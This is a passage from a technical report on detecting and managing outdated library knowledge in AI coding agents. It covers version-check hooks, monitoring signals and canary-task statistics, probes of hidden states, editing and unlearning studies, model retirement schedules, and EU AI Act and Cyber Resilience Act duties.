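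The agent also needs permission and network access to check a correction against the official registry. DeepSeek accepted the suggested hashes after checking them this way, and Gemini 3 accepted the date once it could go online. But a check doesn't help if the agent then rejects the result, as DeepSeek did with the MySQL connector. The instructions should therefore tell the agent to rely on the registry for whether a release exists, even if the version number looks wrong.

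A hook can also require a check before the agent replaces a newer value with an older one:

```python
from packaging.version import Version

def needs_check(current, proposed):
    return Version(proposed) < Version(current)

needs_check("26.7.0", "9.7.0")   # True
```

Here, `current` is the version in the manifest or, for a new dependency, the one the registry returned. If the function returns `True`, the hook holds the edit until the agent gives a reason that doesn't rely on memory, such as a compatibility limit. The MySQL case and the user reports show why such a rule could help, but no experiment has measured how well it works.

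The same rule can apply when an agent wants to change a date to an earlier one. The agent should first compare the date with the system clock and look for a reason in the project, since some tests use a fixed date on purpose. If neither explains the date, the agent should leave it alone and ask.

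## Monitoring a running agent for outdated knowledge

A good test result from before deployment becomes less informative over time, so operators need signals that show when the agent starts making more outdated choices. Tools the team already runs can provide some of these signals with little extra work.

### What can be observed

The signals below are listed roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most. A canary task is a small task with a known correct answer that the team runs regularly.

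| Signal | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecation warnings | Calls that still run but are due for removal | Changes without a warning, and code that no test runs |
| Type-checker errors | Missing functions and wrong arguments | Functions that behave differently under the same signature |
| Gap between chosen and latest versions | Old versions in the manifest | Old calls written for a new version |
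| Vulnerability scans | Versions with published flaws | Old versions with no known flaw |
| Retries after API errors | Outdated calls that fail | Outdated calls that run |
| Human corrections | Old conventions and wrong behaviour | Anything the reviewer doesn't notice |
| Canary tasks | Changes that the tasks cover | All other changes |

Python hides many deprecation warnings by default, so the harness has to turn them on:

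```bash
python -W default app.py   # also shows warnings that Python normally hides
```

An old project may print hundreds of deprecation warnings. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that developers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated API uses. The monitor should therefore count only warnings from lines the agent wrote or changed.

A type checker compares code with the installed library without running the code. Wang and colleagues type-checked 724 programs written by GPT-5.4 and then ran each program's tests. The check flagged about 23% of the programs, including those whose dependencies failed to install, but more than a third of the flagged programs passed their tests. Another 37% of all the programs passed the check but failed their tests, often because of mistakes unrelated to library versions. Type errors are useful feedback for the agent, but the number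 of them is a poor measure of how outdated its knowledge is.

The version gap is more informative if the team follows it over time. Suppose the monitor records the median number of days between the release of the version the agent chose and the release of the latest one. These figures are invented:

```text
            versions from memory    versions from the registry
October     290 days                0 days
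November    321 days                4 days
December    351 days                0 days
```

The gap grows by about a month every month if the agent writes versions from memory, but stays near the length of the cooldown if the agent looks them up in the registry. A hook that corrects old versions will hide this pattern in the finished manifests, so the monitor should record the versions the hook blocked and leave out versions the team pins on purpose.

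Vulnerability scans need to run daily, since researchers can find a flaw in a version long after the agent chose it. Only flaws that were already public when the agent chose the version count as its mistakes. Someone also needs to be responsible for handling the alerts. In the survey that OpenSSF described, 43% of teams with a dedicated security team or role for AI threats fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of other teams. This is a correlation, and better-funded teams may be more likely both to have dedicated security staff and to fix alerts quickly.

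The harness's log records a retry as an error, such as an `AttributeError` or a rejected request, followed by a second attempt. Reviewers can use retries to find outdated knowledge that the agent corrected by itself, which nobody would see in the finished code. They can learn more from human corrections, but these arrive late and people rarely explain the cause, so reviewers need a label such as "outdated" to attach to them.

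A count of zero may mean that a monitor isn't working. Singh and colleagues counted how often their system found a stored record past its refresh date. The count was zero both when scheduled refreshing worked and when they turned it off, because turning it off also disabled the check. They recommend logging the time of each refresh instead. For the other signals, the team can plant an outdated call in a test project once a month and see whether the monitor reports it.

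### Canary tasks that can fail

If the model doesn't change, it will keep passing a test suite pinned to old library versions even as its knowledge becomes outdated, because calls such as `np.trapz` still work in those versions. Canary tasks therefore have to run against current releases, or the newest ones that the cooldown allows.

Before each round, the system should install those releases and run a stored reference solution for every task. If a reference solution fails, its task is out of date, and someone has to correct the task before the agent's result on it is meaningful. The request given to the agent stays the same.

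*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on both a persistent set of tasks and a fresh one. An ageing agent needs both because, at the rates of change given earlier, a fixed set covers few of the changes. If about 1% of NumPy's functions change in a year, only about one task in a fixed set of 110 that use one function each would be affected. Even if each task used 20 NumPy functions, only about 6% of the tasks would contain a call that fails outright after a year. A persistent set shows the trend, but the team also needs new tasks from each month's release notes to test how the agent handles the latest changes.

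### How many tasks a round needs

Suppose the agent passes 80% of its canary tasks and the team wants to notice a fall to 70%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (the power). These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. If each round uses fresh tasks, the number needed per round is about

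n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290.

Some of the variation comes from one round having harder tasks than the other. Repeating the same tasks removes it, and then only the tasks whose result changes matter. If 12% turn from pass to fail and 2% turn from fail to pass, the number is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 + 0.02) / (0.12 − 0.02)² ≈ 110.

For example, an agent passes 88 of 110 tasks in October and 77 in December. Thirteen tasks have turned from pass to fail and two the other way. If nothing had changed, each of the 15 would have been equally likely to go in either direction:

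```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(13, 15, 0.5).pvalue   # 0.007
```

A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a hundred comparisons. If each round used fresh tasks, the same totals of 88 and 77 would give a p-value of about 0.09, which is too high to act on.

The saving depends on how consistent the agent is. If 17% of tasks change from pass to fail and 7% change from fail to pass, the net fall is still 10 percentage points, but the team needs about 190 tasks to detect it. Running the whole set twice on one day shows how many results change by chance.

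Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Twelve independent comparisons a year at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the team should rerun the tasks before acting on a result. A CUSUM chart may work better for detecting a slow decline. It adds up small shortfalls from round to round and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

### Separating an outdated model from other changes

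An agent's quality may fall for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained for six weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model's weights were unaffected. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March to make responses faster. On 26 March it made a caching change that had a bug, and on 16 April it added an instruction to write less. Each change reached different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic could not tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its internal evaluations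 did not reproduce the problem.

A control set of tasks on APIs that have not changed helps to separate these causes. The agent runs these tasks with the same prompt, harness and model as the canary tasks. A team can choose the APIs with a version table like the one Cipollone and colleagues used. Such a table doesn't record changes in behaviour, so the team should also check that the reference solution for each control task gives the same result under the old and new versions.

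| Tasks on changed APIs | Control tasks | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Steady | Outdated model knowledge, documentation or instruction file |
| Fall | Fall | Changed prompt, harness, model or test machine |
| Steady | Fall | A fault in the control tasks, or a change that affects only some kinds of work |

Testing directly whether one set's score fell ten points more than the other's takes about 140 tasks in each set, if 2% of the control tasks flip from pass to fail by chance and another 2% flip from fail to pass. The control set must also match real users' settings and session lengths. Otherwise it could miss a fault, as Anthropic's evaluations did.

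When only the tasks on changed APIs fall, the team can run the agent's failed code against an older version of the library:

```bash
uv run --with pytest --with numpy==1.26.4 pytest   # passes
uv run --with pytest --with numpy pytest           # fails
```

Code that passes only under the old version was once correct, which suggests outdated knowledge. Wang and colleagues used a similar method on programs whose dependencies would not install, replacing the failing version with one up to three releases away and leaving the code unchanged. This fixed 17% to 55% of the installations, depending on the model, so the version had caused those failures, not the code.

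When results on both sets fall, the next step is to restore the previous prompt and harness, one at a time, with the same model. If neither change brings the results back, the provider may have changed the model or the machines that run it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a catalogue of failures in measuring AI systems, warns that monitoring error rates will not reveal a silent update by a provider, because the requests still succeed and only the answers differ.

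*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for such updates that costs about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices. Once an hour, the test sends the model the single letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little each time, so the test compares averages over two consecutive periods of 24 samples.

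Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes among 189 model services from ten providers. All but three were in models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers answered their questions but declined to give details, so it is uncertain how many of the 37 changes were real. The test also doesn't show whether a change affects coding, and only 23% of the services on one large marketplace return the probabilities it needs. Services that don't return them have to be monitored with the control set, which costs more.

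One failed task is not enough evidence that the provider changed something. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all its tests one day, then wrote a version that failed one test the next day. The paper suggests an unannounced infrastructure change as the cause. But models can write different code for the same prompt, so one run per day can't distinguish such a change from chance.

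A changed model may also ask for approval more or less often, and the pass rate may not show it. *RADE* measures such changes as the share of requests for which two versions of a system choose different types of outcome, such as answering, declining, asking a person or acting. Someone should read the requests where the outcomes differ, though a difference isn't necessarily bad.

### Detecting outdated answers inside the model

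All the signals so far depend on the agent's output. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) instead examined a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while it answers. They asked six models about 1,342 facts that change over time, such as who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. Dated records from Wikidata, a public database, showed which answers had changed since each model's cutoff.

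The models' answers were sorted into five categories. The examples here use GitHub's checkout action, with v7 as the current version. In the first two rows, the model's training cutoff came after v7 was released, and in the others it came while v5 was the newest version.

| Category | Changed since the cutoff? | The model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Correct | `v7` |
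| Anachronism | No | Already out of date at the cutoff | `v4` |
| Stale recall | Yes | Already out of date at the cutoff | `v4` |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Correct at the cutoff | `v5` |
| Confabulation | Yes | Matches no recorded answer | `v12` |

Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama 2 who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. It named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before the model's cutoff. This is stale recall because the club had changed coach again since the cutoff.

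Elbadry and colleagues' detector is a linear probe. It takes the hidden state at the start of the answer, multiplies each number in it by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the probe predicts that the fact has changed since the cutoff. They trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the probe could have relied on the year in the question.

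AUROC measures accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model, while methods based on confidence, consistency or signs of a wrong answer averaged 0.49 to 0.56. Models were often very confident in outdated answers, and a check that flagged the least certain fifth of all answers missed 55% of the outdated ones.

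The best method that didn't use the model's hidden states was the earlier formula for the chance of a change, 1 − exp(−rA), with r taken from how often each fact had changed before the cutoff. In a simulation, each method chose 20% of the questions for an outside check:

| Method of choosing | Outdated facts found |
|---|---|
| Random | 20% |
| Uncertainty about the first word | 45% |
| History of changes | 49% |
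| Probe | 63% |

It is unclear what the probe detects. A model can't have learned of a change that happened after its training data ended, so the hidden states may reflect how likely a change was. Elbadry and colleagues found that when a fact had changed between two models' cutoffs, the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score on the same question at least 97.5% of the time. They take this as evidence that the score reflects each model's own knowledge. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so the scores may not be directly comparable.

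The models had at most 9 billion parameters and cutoffs no later than June 2024. The questions had short answers, and Elbadry and colleagues leave software APIs to future work. For the method to work on code, several things would have to hold:

- The operator needs access to hidden states, which in practice means running a model with public weights.
- The training examples need dated API changes with labels. They also need the project's library version.
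- The signal has to exist for APIs. Code rarely mentions dates, and the probe's score fell to 0.78 for the facts that appeared least often beside a date in a large collection of web text.
- The signal has to survive in long sessions, where the model writes hundreds of calls with files and error messages in its input.

Outdated calls may also be too rare for the probe to be practical. Suppose 2% of an agent's calls are outdated and the probe works as well as in the simulation. It would flag 200 of every 1,000 calls, and only about 13 of those 200 would be outdated. The history of changes is easier to use today because release notes already contain it. A team can start by checking the agent's calls to the APIs that have changed most often.

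### Asking the model

Monitoring would be simpler if a model could flag which of its answers might be outdated, but the newest evidence on model confidence mostly concerns facts that don't change. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how likely they were to answer trivia questions correctly, both before and after answering. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) explicitly excludes claims whose truth changes over time.

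*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for GPT-5. Qian, Wang and colleagues asked models about dated financial facts, such as the inflation rate in a given month, and had them say whether they knew the answer or were guessing. GPT-5 said it was guessing for essentially all the facts from after its knowledge cutoff. It also said so for 46% of the earlier facts, most of which it answered correctly, so a rule to look up every guess would cause many unnecessary searches. Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know 22% of the facts from after its cutoff.

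Those questions are easier in one respect than a request for code, because each named a month that a model can compare with its cutoff, and no older answer existed for that month. A request for code to compute the area under a curve contains no date, and the model knows an answer that used to be right. Elbadry and colleagues tested facts of that kind and found the models' confidence almost useless, though the models were small and old. No study cited here measures whether a current model can flag its own outdated calls. An operator can let the agent report doubts, but should still apply the other checks to all code, including code the agent reports no doubts about.

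### A monitoring plan for one agent

The plan below is for an agent that maintains Python services and GitHub workflows for one team, opens pull requests and may merge small ones by itself. One person is responsible for the agent and its results. The thresholds are starting points for the team to adjust after a few months, and no study has tested them.

| Signal | Frequency | Threshold | Who is told | Response |
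|---|---|---|---|---|
| New deprecation warnings or type errors | Every change | One in the agent's lines | The agent, then the reviewer | Repair or explain it before merging |
| Version gap, including blocked attempts | Weekly | Growth for four weeks in a row | Owner | Check the hook and the registry access |
| Vulnerability scan | Daily | A high or critical flaw that was public when the agent chose the version | Owner and security contact, the same day | Reduce permissions and replace the version |
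| Retries after API errors | Weekly | Twice the average of the last eight weeks | Owner | Read 20 logs and add the missing documentation |
| Corrections labelled "outdated" | Weekly | Three in a week | Owner | Turn each one into a canary task |
| Control set, 110 tasks | Monthly, and after any change of prompt, harness or model | A significant fall that a rerun confirms | Owner, and the provider if its model is the likely cause | Reduce permissions and restore the last working setup |
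| Canary set, 110 repeated tasks | Monthly | A significant fall that a rerun confirms | Owner and team lead | Reduce permissions and find the cause |
| New tasks from release notes, 10 a month | Monthly | Four failures | Owner | Add documentation and test again |

Permissions should also drop when an outdated call has altered data or production behaviour without an error, or when a monitor has sent no report for two of its normal periods. The harness should make the change automatically, so that the agent doesn't keep its full permissions while people discuss the alert. In a simple configuration, it could look like this:

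```yaml
reduced_permissions:
  allowed: [read_files, edit_branch, run_tests, open_pull_request]
  needs_approval: [merge, deploy, add_dependency, edit_workflow]
```

The agent can still do useful work, but a person sees every change before it takes effect. The owner restores full permissions once someone has identified the cause and the failed check has passed twice. The owner should also keep the logs and the reason for each decision, which some operators need to meet legal monitoring duties. If new documentation and better hooks haven't restored the canary results within a month, the owner should consider replacing the model.

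## Updating the weights or replacing the model

Documentation, version hooks and tests work around what a model doesn't know, and for most agents they are enough. They are harder to maintain on an air-gapped system, which has no connection to outside networks. The agent can still read the installed packages, but someone has to carry in and update copies of the registry and the documentation. A team that hosts its own model may also keep it for years, and the agent has to look up more APIs each year. Some habits also persist even when the model has the correct information. Microsoft's agent, for example, ran the old SharePoint generator although the prompt named the new tool. In any of these cases, an operator can change the model's weights or replace the model.

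Changing the weights increasingly requires a model whose weights are public. OpenAI used to let customers train their own versions of its models, but from 6 January 2027 even existing customers can't start new training jobs through its self-service platform. Versions they have already trained will shut down when their base models do.

### Editing in the new call

Model editing changes part of the weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular kind of prompt. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, first released in November 2025, compared ten editing methods on deprecated Python APIs and then improved the best of them. The improved method, AdaLoRA-L, chooses which of the model's layers to edit:

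1. For each training example, it calculates how strongly each weight affects the model's error on the new call.
2. It squares these values and averages them over each layer, which gives the layer a score for that API.
3. It leaves alone the layers that score highly for every API, because they probably hold general knowledge.
4. It trains only the layers that matter mainly for the API in question.

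The examples came from public functions that use a current API. The researchers cut each function off just before the API call and kept it only if the model wrote the deprecated call in all three attempts. This left 905 to 1,401 examples for each of three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters.

After editing, the models wrote the new call in 98% to 99% of the training examples and in 74% to 84% of other functions that needed the same API. In unrelated code, they chose the same API as before 80% to 88% of the time, compared with 49% to 55% when the edits could change every layer. Scores on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, changed by less than one point.

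The study also tested a rewriting program that replaces the old name in the model's output and has the model finish the line, without changing the weights. The program produced the right name in about 97% of the other functions, more often than editing did, but took roughly twice as long. The study argues that editing gives more accurate parameters, but its evidence comes from lines the edited models had trained on. They reproduced 64% to 92% of those lines exactly, compared with 13% to 23% for the rewriting program. In the other functions, the shares were 10% to 21% with editing and 14% to 23% with rewriting. An air-gapped team with a list of old and new names could therefore start with the rewriting program.

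With either method, the right name may not be enough. These two PyTorch calls return the third result in different forms:

```python
U, S, V = torch.svd(A)            # old call
U, S, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(A)    # new call: Vh is V transposed, for real A
```

If the rest of the function still expects `V`, it may calculate the wrong answer without an error.

### Unlearning the old call

Unlearning trains a model to stop writing something, and the simplest version gives it no guidance on what to write instead. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, applied such a method to StarCoder2-3B. The share of completions with the deprecated call fell from 57.4% to 11.7%, but after training only 18.6% contained the right replacement, and the other 69.7% contained neither.

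Their own method, CURE, adds a second term to the training objective:

loss = suppression of the old call − log σ(a_new − a_old)

Here, a_new and a_old are the average log-probabilities per token that the model assigns to the new and old versions of the code, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The second term shrinks as a_new rises relative to a_old. The old versions were real functions from public code, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrote many of them to use the current API. With CURE, the old call fell to 4.2% and the replacement rose to 51.6%.

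Those results come from the functions used in training. Tran and colleagues also tested the four models on other functions, which people had already written with the current API. Even before training, the models wrote the old call in these functions only 5% to 11% of the time, so there was less to correct.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, argue against training a model towards a single replacement for a deprecated function. They had a model complete a function that checks whether an object has reached its goal. One of five completions used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its official replacement, and three used other functions, such as `torch.abs`, that could also work. Liu and colleagues therefore wanted to remove the old call but keep the model's other choices.

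Gradient difference gave the best balance among eight unlearning methods tested on three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. The method raises the model's error on completions that use the deprecated call and lowers its error on other completions that the model wrote itself. Across the three models, deprecated calls fell from about 31% of completions to 4%, and the official replacement rose from 16% to 23%. The results were almost the same on functions held back from training. Training took about eight hours on a single graphics processor.

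A low rate of deprecated calls can also mean that training has damaged the model. Another method, which trains on random labels, cut the rate to almost zero, but in the example above, four of the model's five completions were empty.

Liu and colleagues also reran AdaLoRA-L. The table compares the methods on the functions used in training:

| Method | Model | Old call | Official replacement | HumanEval |
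|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA-L (rerun) | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 33.5% → 0.8% | 19.6% → 88.0% | 51.8% → 4.3% |
| Gradient difference | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 33.5% → 5.4% | 19.6% → 35.3% | 51.8% → 51.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L (rerun) | StarCoder2-3B | 28.3% → 0.4% | 13.6% → 36.1% | 31.7% → 7.3% |
| Gradient difference | StarCoder2-3B | 28.3% → 3.8% | 13.6% → 15.0% | 31.7% → 31.1% |
| CURE | StarCoder2-3B | 57.4% → 4.2% | 7.2% → 51.6% | 18.0% → 15.2% |

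AdaLoRA-L produced more replacements than gradient difference on both models, but it ruined their general ability. Its original study had found almost no harm. Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to repeated editing on a large scale. The original HumanEval test may have involved far fewer edits to each model, which would explain the conflict. An operator should therefore test general coding ability after all the planned edits, not after one.

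CURE caused a smaller but not negligible loss. Across its four models, the first-attempt HumanEval score fell by 3% to 16% of its original value. The two studies that used StarCoder2-3B measured very different starting scores for it, 31.7% and 18.0%, so the changes are more comparable across the studies than the scores themselves.

Unlearning worked less well on APIs deprecated after a model's training cutoff, which are the ones that most need correcting as the model ages. After unlearning with gradient difference, StarCoder2 still used the old call in 16.0% of completions for these APIs, compared with 3.5% for those deprecated earlier. For DeepSeek-Coder, the shares were 12.2% and 1.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data presented the later-deprecated calls as entirely valid and contained little about their replacements. The post-cutoff groups had only three and seven APIs,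 so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The largest models in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, while Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from 2026, has more than fifty times as many. All three studies checked short completions for API names without running the code, so none shows that an agent would finish more tasks after such training.

### Projects that still need the old call

A project pinned to NumPy 1.26 needs `np.trapz`, and a model trained to always write `np.trapezoid` would break it. CURE may make this mistake more likely because it trains the model to write the new call in functions that people wrote for the old one, and some of those functions may have come from projects where the old call was correct. None of the three studies tested whether a changed model could still use the old API when asked, so nobody knows how reliably it would do so.

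There is a practical way to limit the risk. Liu and colleagues used LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights untouched and stores the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter. The operator can load the adapter only for projects that use the new version:

```python
from packaging.version import Version

def choose_adapter(numpy_version):
    return "numpy2-calls" if Version(numpy_version) >= Version("2.0") else None
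```

Before using the adapter, the team should add tasks to its test set in which the manifest requires the old call.

### When a provider retires a model

Users of a hosted model have to replace it eventually. These are some of the retirements that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced:

| Model | Announced | Ends | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
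| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | GPT-6 Sol |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring public models and gave exactly 60 for Opus 4.5. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, but it gave only three months for GPT-4.1. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after the shutdown. Amazon Bedrock and Google's hosting service set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so operators have to check the dates for the platform they use.

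Requests to a retired Claude model return a 404 error, and Google's *model versions* describes the same result for most requests to its retired models. The operator at least learns from the error that something has changed. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists a 1 December 2026 notice from Google announcing automatic routing for Gemini 2.5 models. With such routing, an agent could keep running on a model that its operator has never tested.

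A team facing a retirement needs to:

1. Find every program that uses the old model. Anthropic's usage export lists models by API key, and OpenAI's list of models has a `shutdown_date` field that a script can check.
2. Change the model's name in each request and remove settings that the new model rejects, such as `temperature` for recent Claude models.
3. Compare the tools that the two models use.
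4. Run the same representative tasks on both models, and compare the results, speed and cost before switching.

The third step is easy to miss. Google shut down a preview of its Antigravity agent in October 2026, and the replacement uses a different name and parameter for listing a folder:

```text
list_files(path)          # old agent
list_dir(DirectoryPath)   # new agent
```

If a hook runs only when it sees the old tool name, it will stop checking anything and give no error.

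### Prompts tuned to the old model

The hosting company DigitalOcean advises customers to review their system prompts when they change models, because a newer model may follow instructions more precisely. A sentence that mostly had no effect on an older model's output can then affect the newer model's.

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, measured how the value of common prompt techniques changes from one model to its successor. They gave six models Python functions to write, with several versions of the prompt, and ran each prompt three times. These are the average numbers of tasks solved out of 195:

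| Model | Plain request | With two examples | With "think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 | 71.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | 75.0 | 74.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | 88.7 | 76.3 |

A team that had added examples to its GPT-3.5 prompt would have dropped from 90 tasks to 85 after switching to GPT-4o, although GPT-4o did slightly better with the plain request. The step-by-step instruction helped Mistral 7B but hurt Mistral Large. For Qwen, the examples lowered the older model's score and raised the newer model's.

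Many of these differences amount to only a few tasks and could be due to chance. All the models are old, Mistral Large is far bigger than Mistral 7B, and none was tested as an agent. The exact figures therefore won't apply to current agents, but Rudyk and colleagues' advice to test prompts again with every new model is sensible and easy to follow. These tests should include a plain version of the prompt, because some instructions may only have compensated for a weakness of the old model.

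Other parts of the setup also need to change. A prompt that states the model's training cutoff needs the new date. The monitoring thresholds are based on averages from the old model, so the team has to measure those averages again before it can interpret an alert.

### How often to replace a model

Replacing a model too often wastes money on testing, while waiting too long lets the losses from outdated knowledge build up. Suppose each replacement costs K and the yearly losses start at zero and grow by s each year. After t years, the team is losing money at a rate of st a year. If it replaces the model every T years, the losses in each period add up to sT²/2, so the average cost per year is

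K/T + sT/2.

The first part falls as T grows and the second part rises. The sum is lowest where its slope, −K/T² + s/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2K/s).

With K = 20,000 and s = 40,000, the best interval is one year and the average cost is 40,000 a year. Replacing the model every six months or every two years would cost 50,000 a year, only 25% more. Because of the square root, an estimate of s that is off by a factor of four changes the interval by only a factor of two, so a rough estimate is still useful.

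K is the easier input to estimate. It includes staff time for testing, rewriting prompts and adjusting hooks, which the team can record during its first replacement. It should also include the cost of new mistakes in the first weeks, which is harder to predict.

Estimating s is more difficult. Monitoring can count outdated calls and the hours people spend correcting them, but the most expensive errors may be ones nobody has noticed. The losses also grow unevenly. They can jump when a major library release breaks many calls at once, and they level off once nearly every task depends on something that has changed.

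Good documentation and hooks reduce s. If they prevent three quarters of the losses in the example, s falls to 10,000 and the best interval becomes two years. Every hosted model in the retirement table will have served for less than two years, so the provider's schedule would force an earlier change. The formula also leaves out other reasons to switch, such as lower prices or better reasoning. The formula is most useful to teams that host their own models and can choose when to switch.

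A replacement model also needs newer habits, which a later cutoff doesn't guarantee, as the comparison of Qwen3.5-397B with Kimi-K2.5 showed. If its habits are as old as the current model's, the team incurs K and the losses stay the same. The team can check for this before switching by giving both models the same tasks without access to the registry and comparing the release dates of the versions they write. Some tasks should involve recently changed calls, since a model can write an old version number alongside up-to-date code.

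## What laws and standards require of those who run agents

Neither the EU's main laws on AI and software security nor US federal law requires the operator of a coding agent to test it for outdated knowledge. Most duties that do apply concern the software an agent helps write, and they fall on the company that sells that software.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places most of its duties on high-risk systems. It distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system and supply it or put it into service under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. A team that uses Claude Code is a deployer and Anthropic is the provider. A company that builds its own agent around someone else's model can be a provider too. Four articles matter for a high-risk system that stays in service for years:

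| Article | Who is bound | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Provider | Design the system to be accurate, robust and secure throughout its life |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, tell the provider about risks, and keep logs for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, under a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner for a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure |

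These duties apply even if the model has not changed. For example, if a high-risk system that assesses claims for public benefits still applies last year's income limit, Articles 15 and 72 would cover that error.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The date for Articles 72 and 73 did not move, but they bind only providers of high-risk systems, so they have little effect until the rules that define such systems apply. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan.

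The law also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new date from these rules, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A system's knowledge goes out of date when nobody changes it, so the exemption covers many of the systems that most need monitoring.

Most coding agents are not high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is on the Act's list, which includes hiring, credit scoring and policing but not programming. It can also be high-risk as a regulated product or as a safety component of one. The Omnibus narrowed that second route. Under its recitals, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes systems meant solely for user assistance or automation.

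A few uses could still bring a coding agent under these rules:

- An agent that assigns work to programmers according to their behaviour, or rates their performance, falls under the employment entry on the list.
- An agent that runs as a safety component of a power grid or water supply falls under the entry for critical infrastructure.
- A company that takes a general agent and gives it a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, with a provider's duties.

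The software an agent writes can also be high-risk, even when the agent is not. If an agent helps build a program that ranks job applicants, the provider of that program has to keep it, including its dependencies, accurate and secure.

One duty in the AI Act does apply to ordinary coding agents. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, which used to require a sufficient level of understanding. A short briefing on training cutoffs and version lag would be a sensible measure, though the law does not specifically require one.

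### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

A software maker is more likely to have duties under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024). The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other provisions apply from 11 December 2027. Breaches of the main duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

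The Act binds the manufacturer, and the definition includes anyone who "has products with digital elements designed, developed or manufactured" and markets them under their own name. It therefore makes no difference whether an employee, a contractor or an agent wrote the code. An agent that adds an old dependency can put the manufacturer in breach of several duties:

- The manufacturer must take care that third-party components, including free open-source ones, do not make the product insecure. Checking a component's update history and looking it up in vulnerability databases are examples of such care, according to the compliance site Sorena, but they are not a mandatory checklist.
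- The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. A flaw counts as exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions.
- The manufacturer must keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the product's components. It has to cover at least the dependencies that the product uses directly.
- During the support period, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay and test the product's security regularly. This period lasts at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time.

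The minimum list of components can leave out some that carry risk, but the duty to fix flaws covers all of a product's components. In the survey that OpenSSF described, teams reviewed indirect dependencies, which other dependencies bring in, only about half the time.

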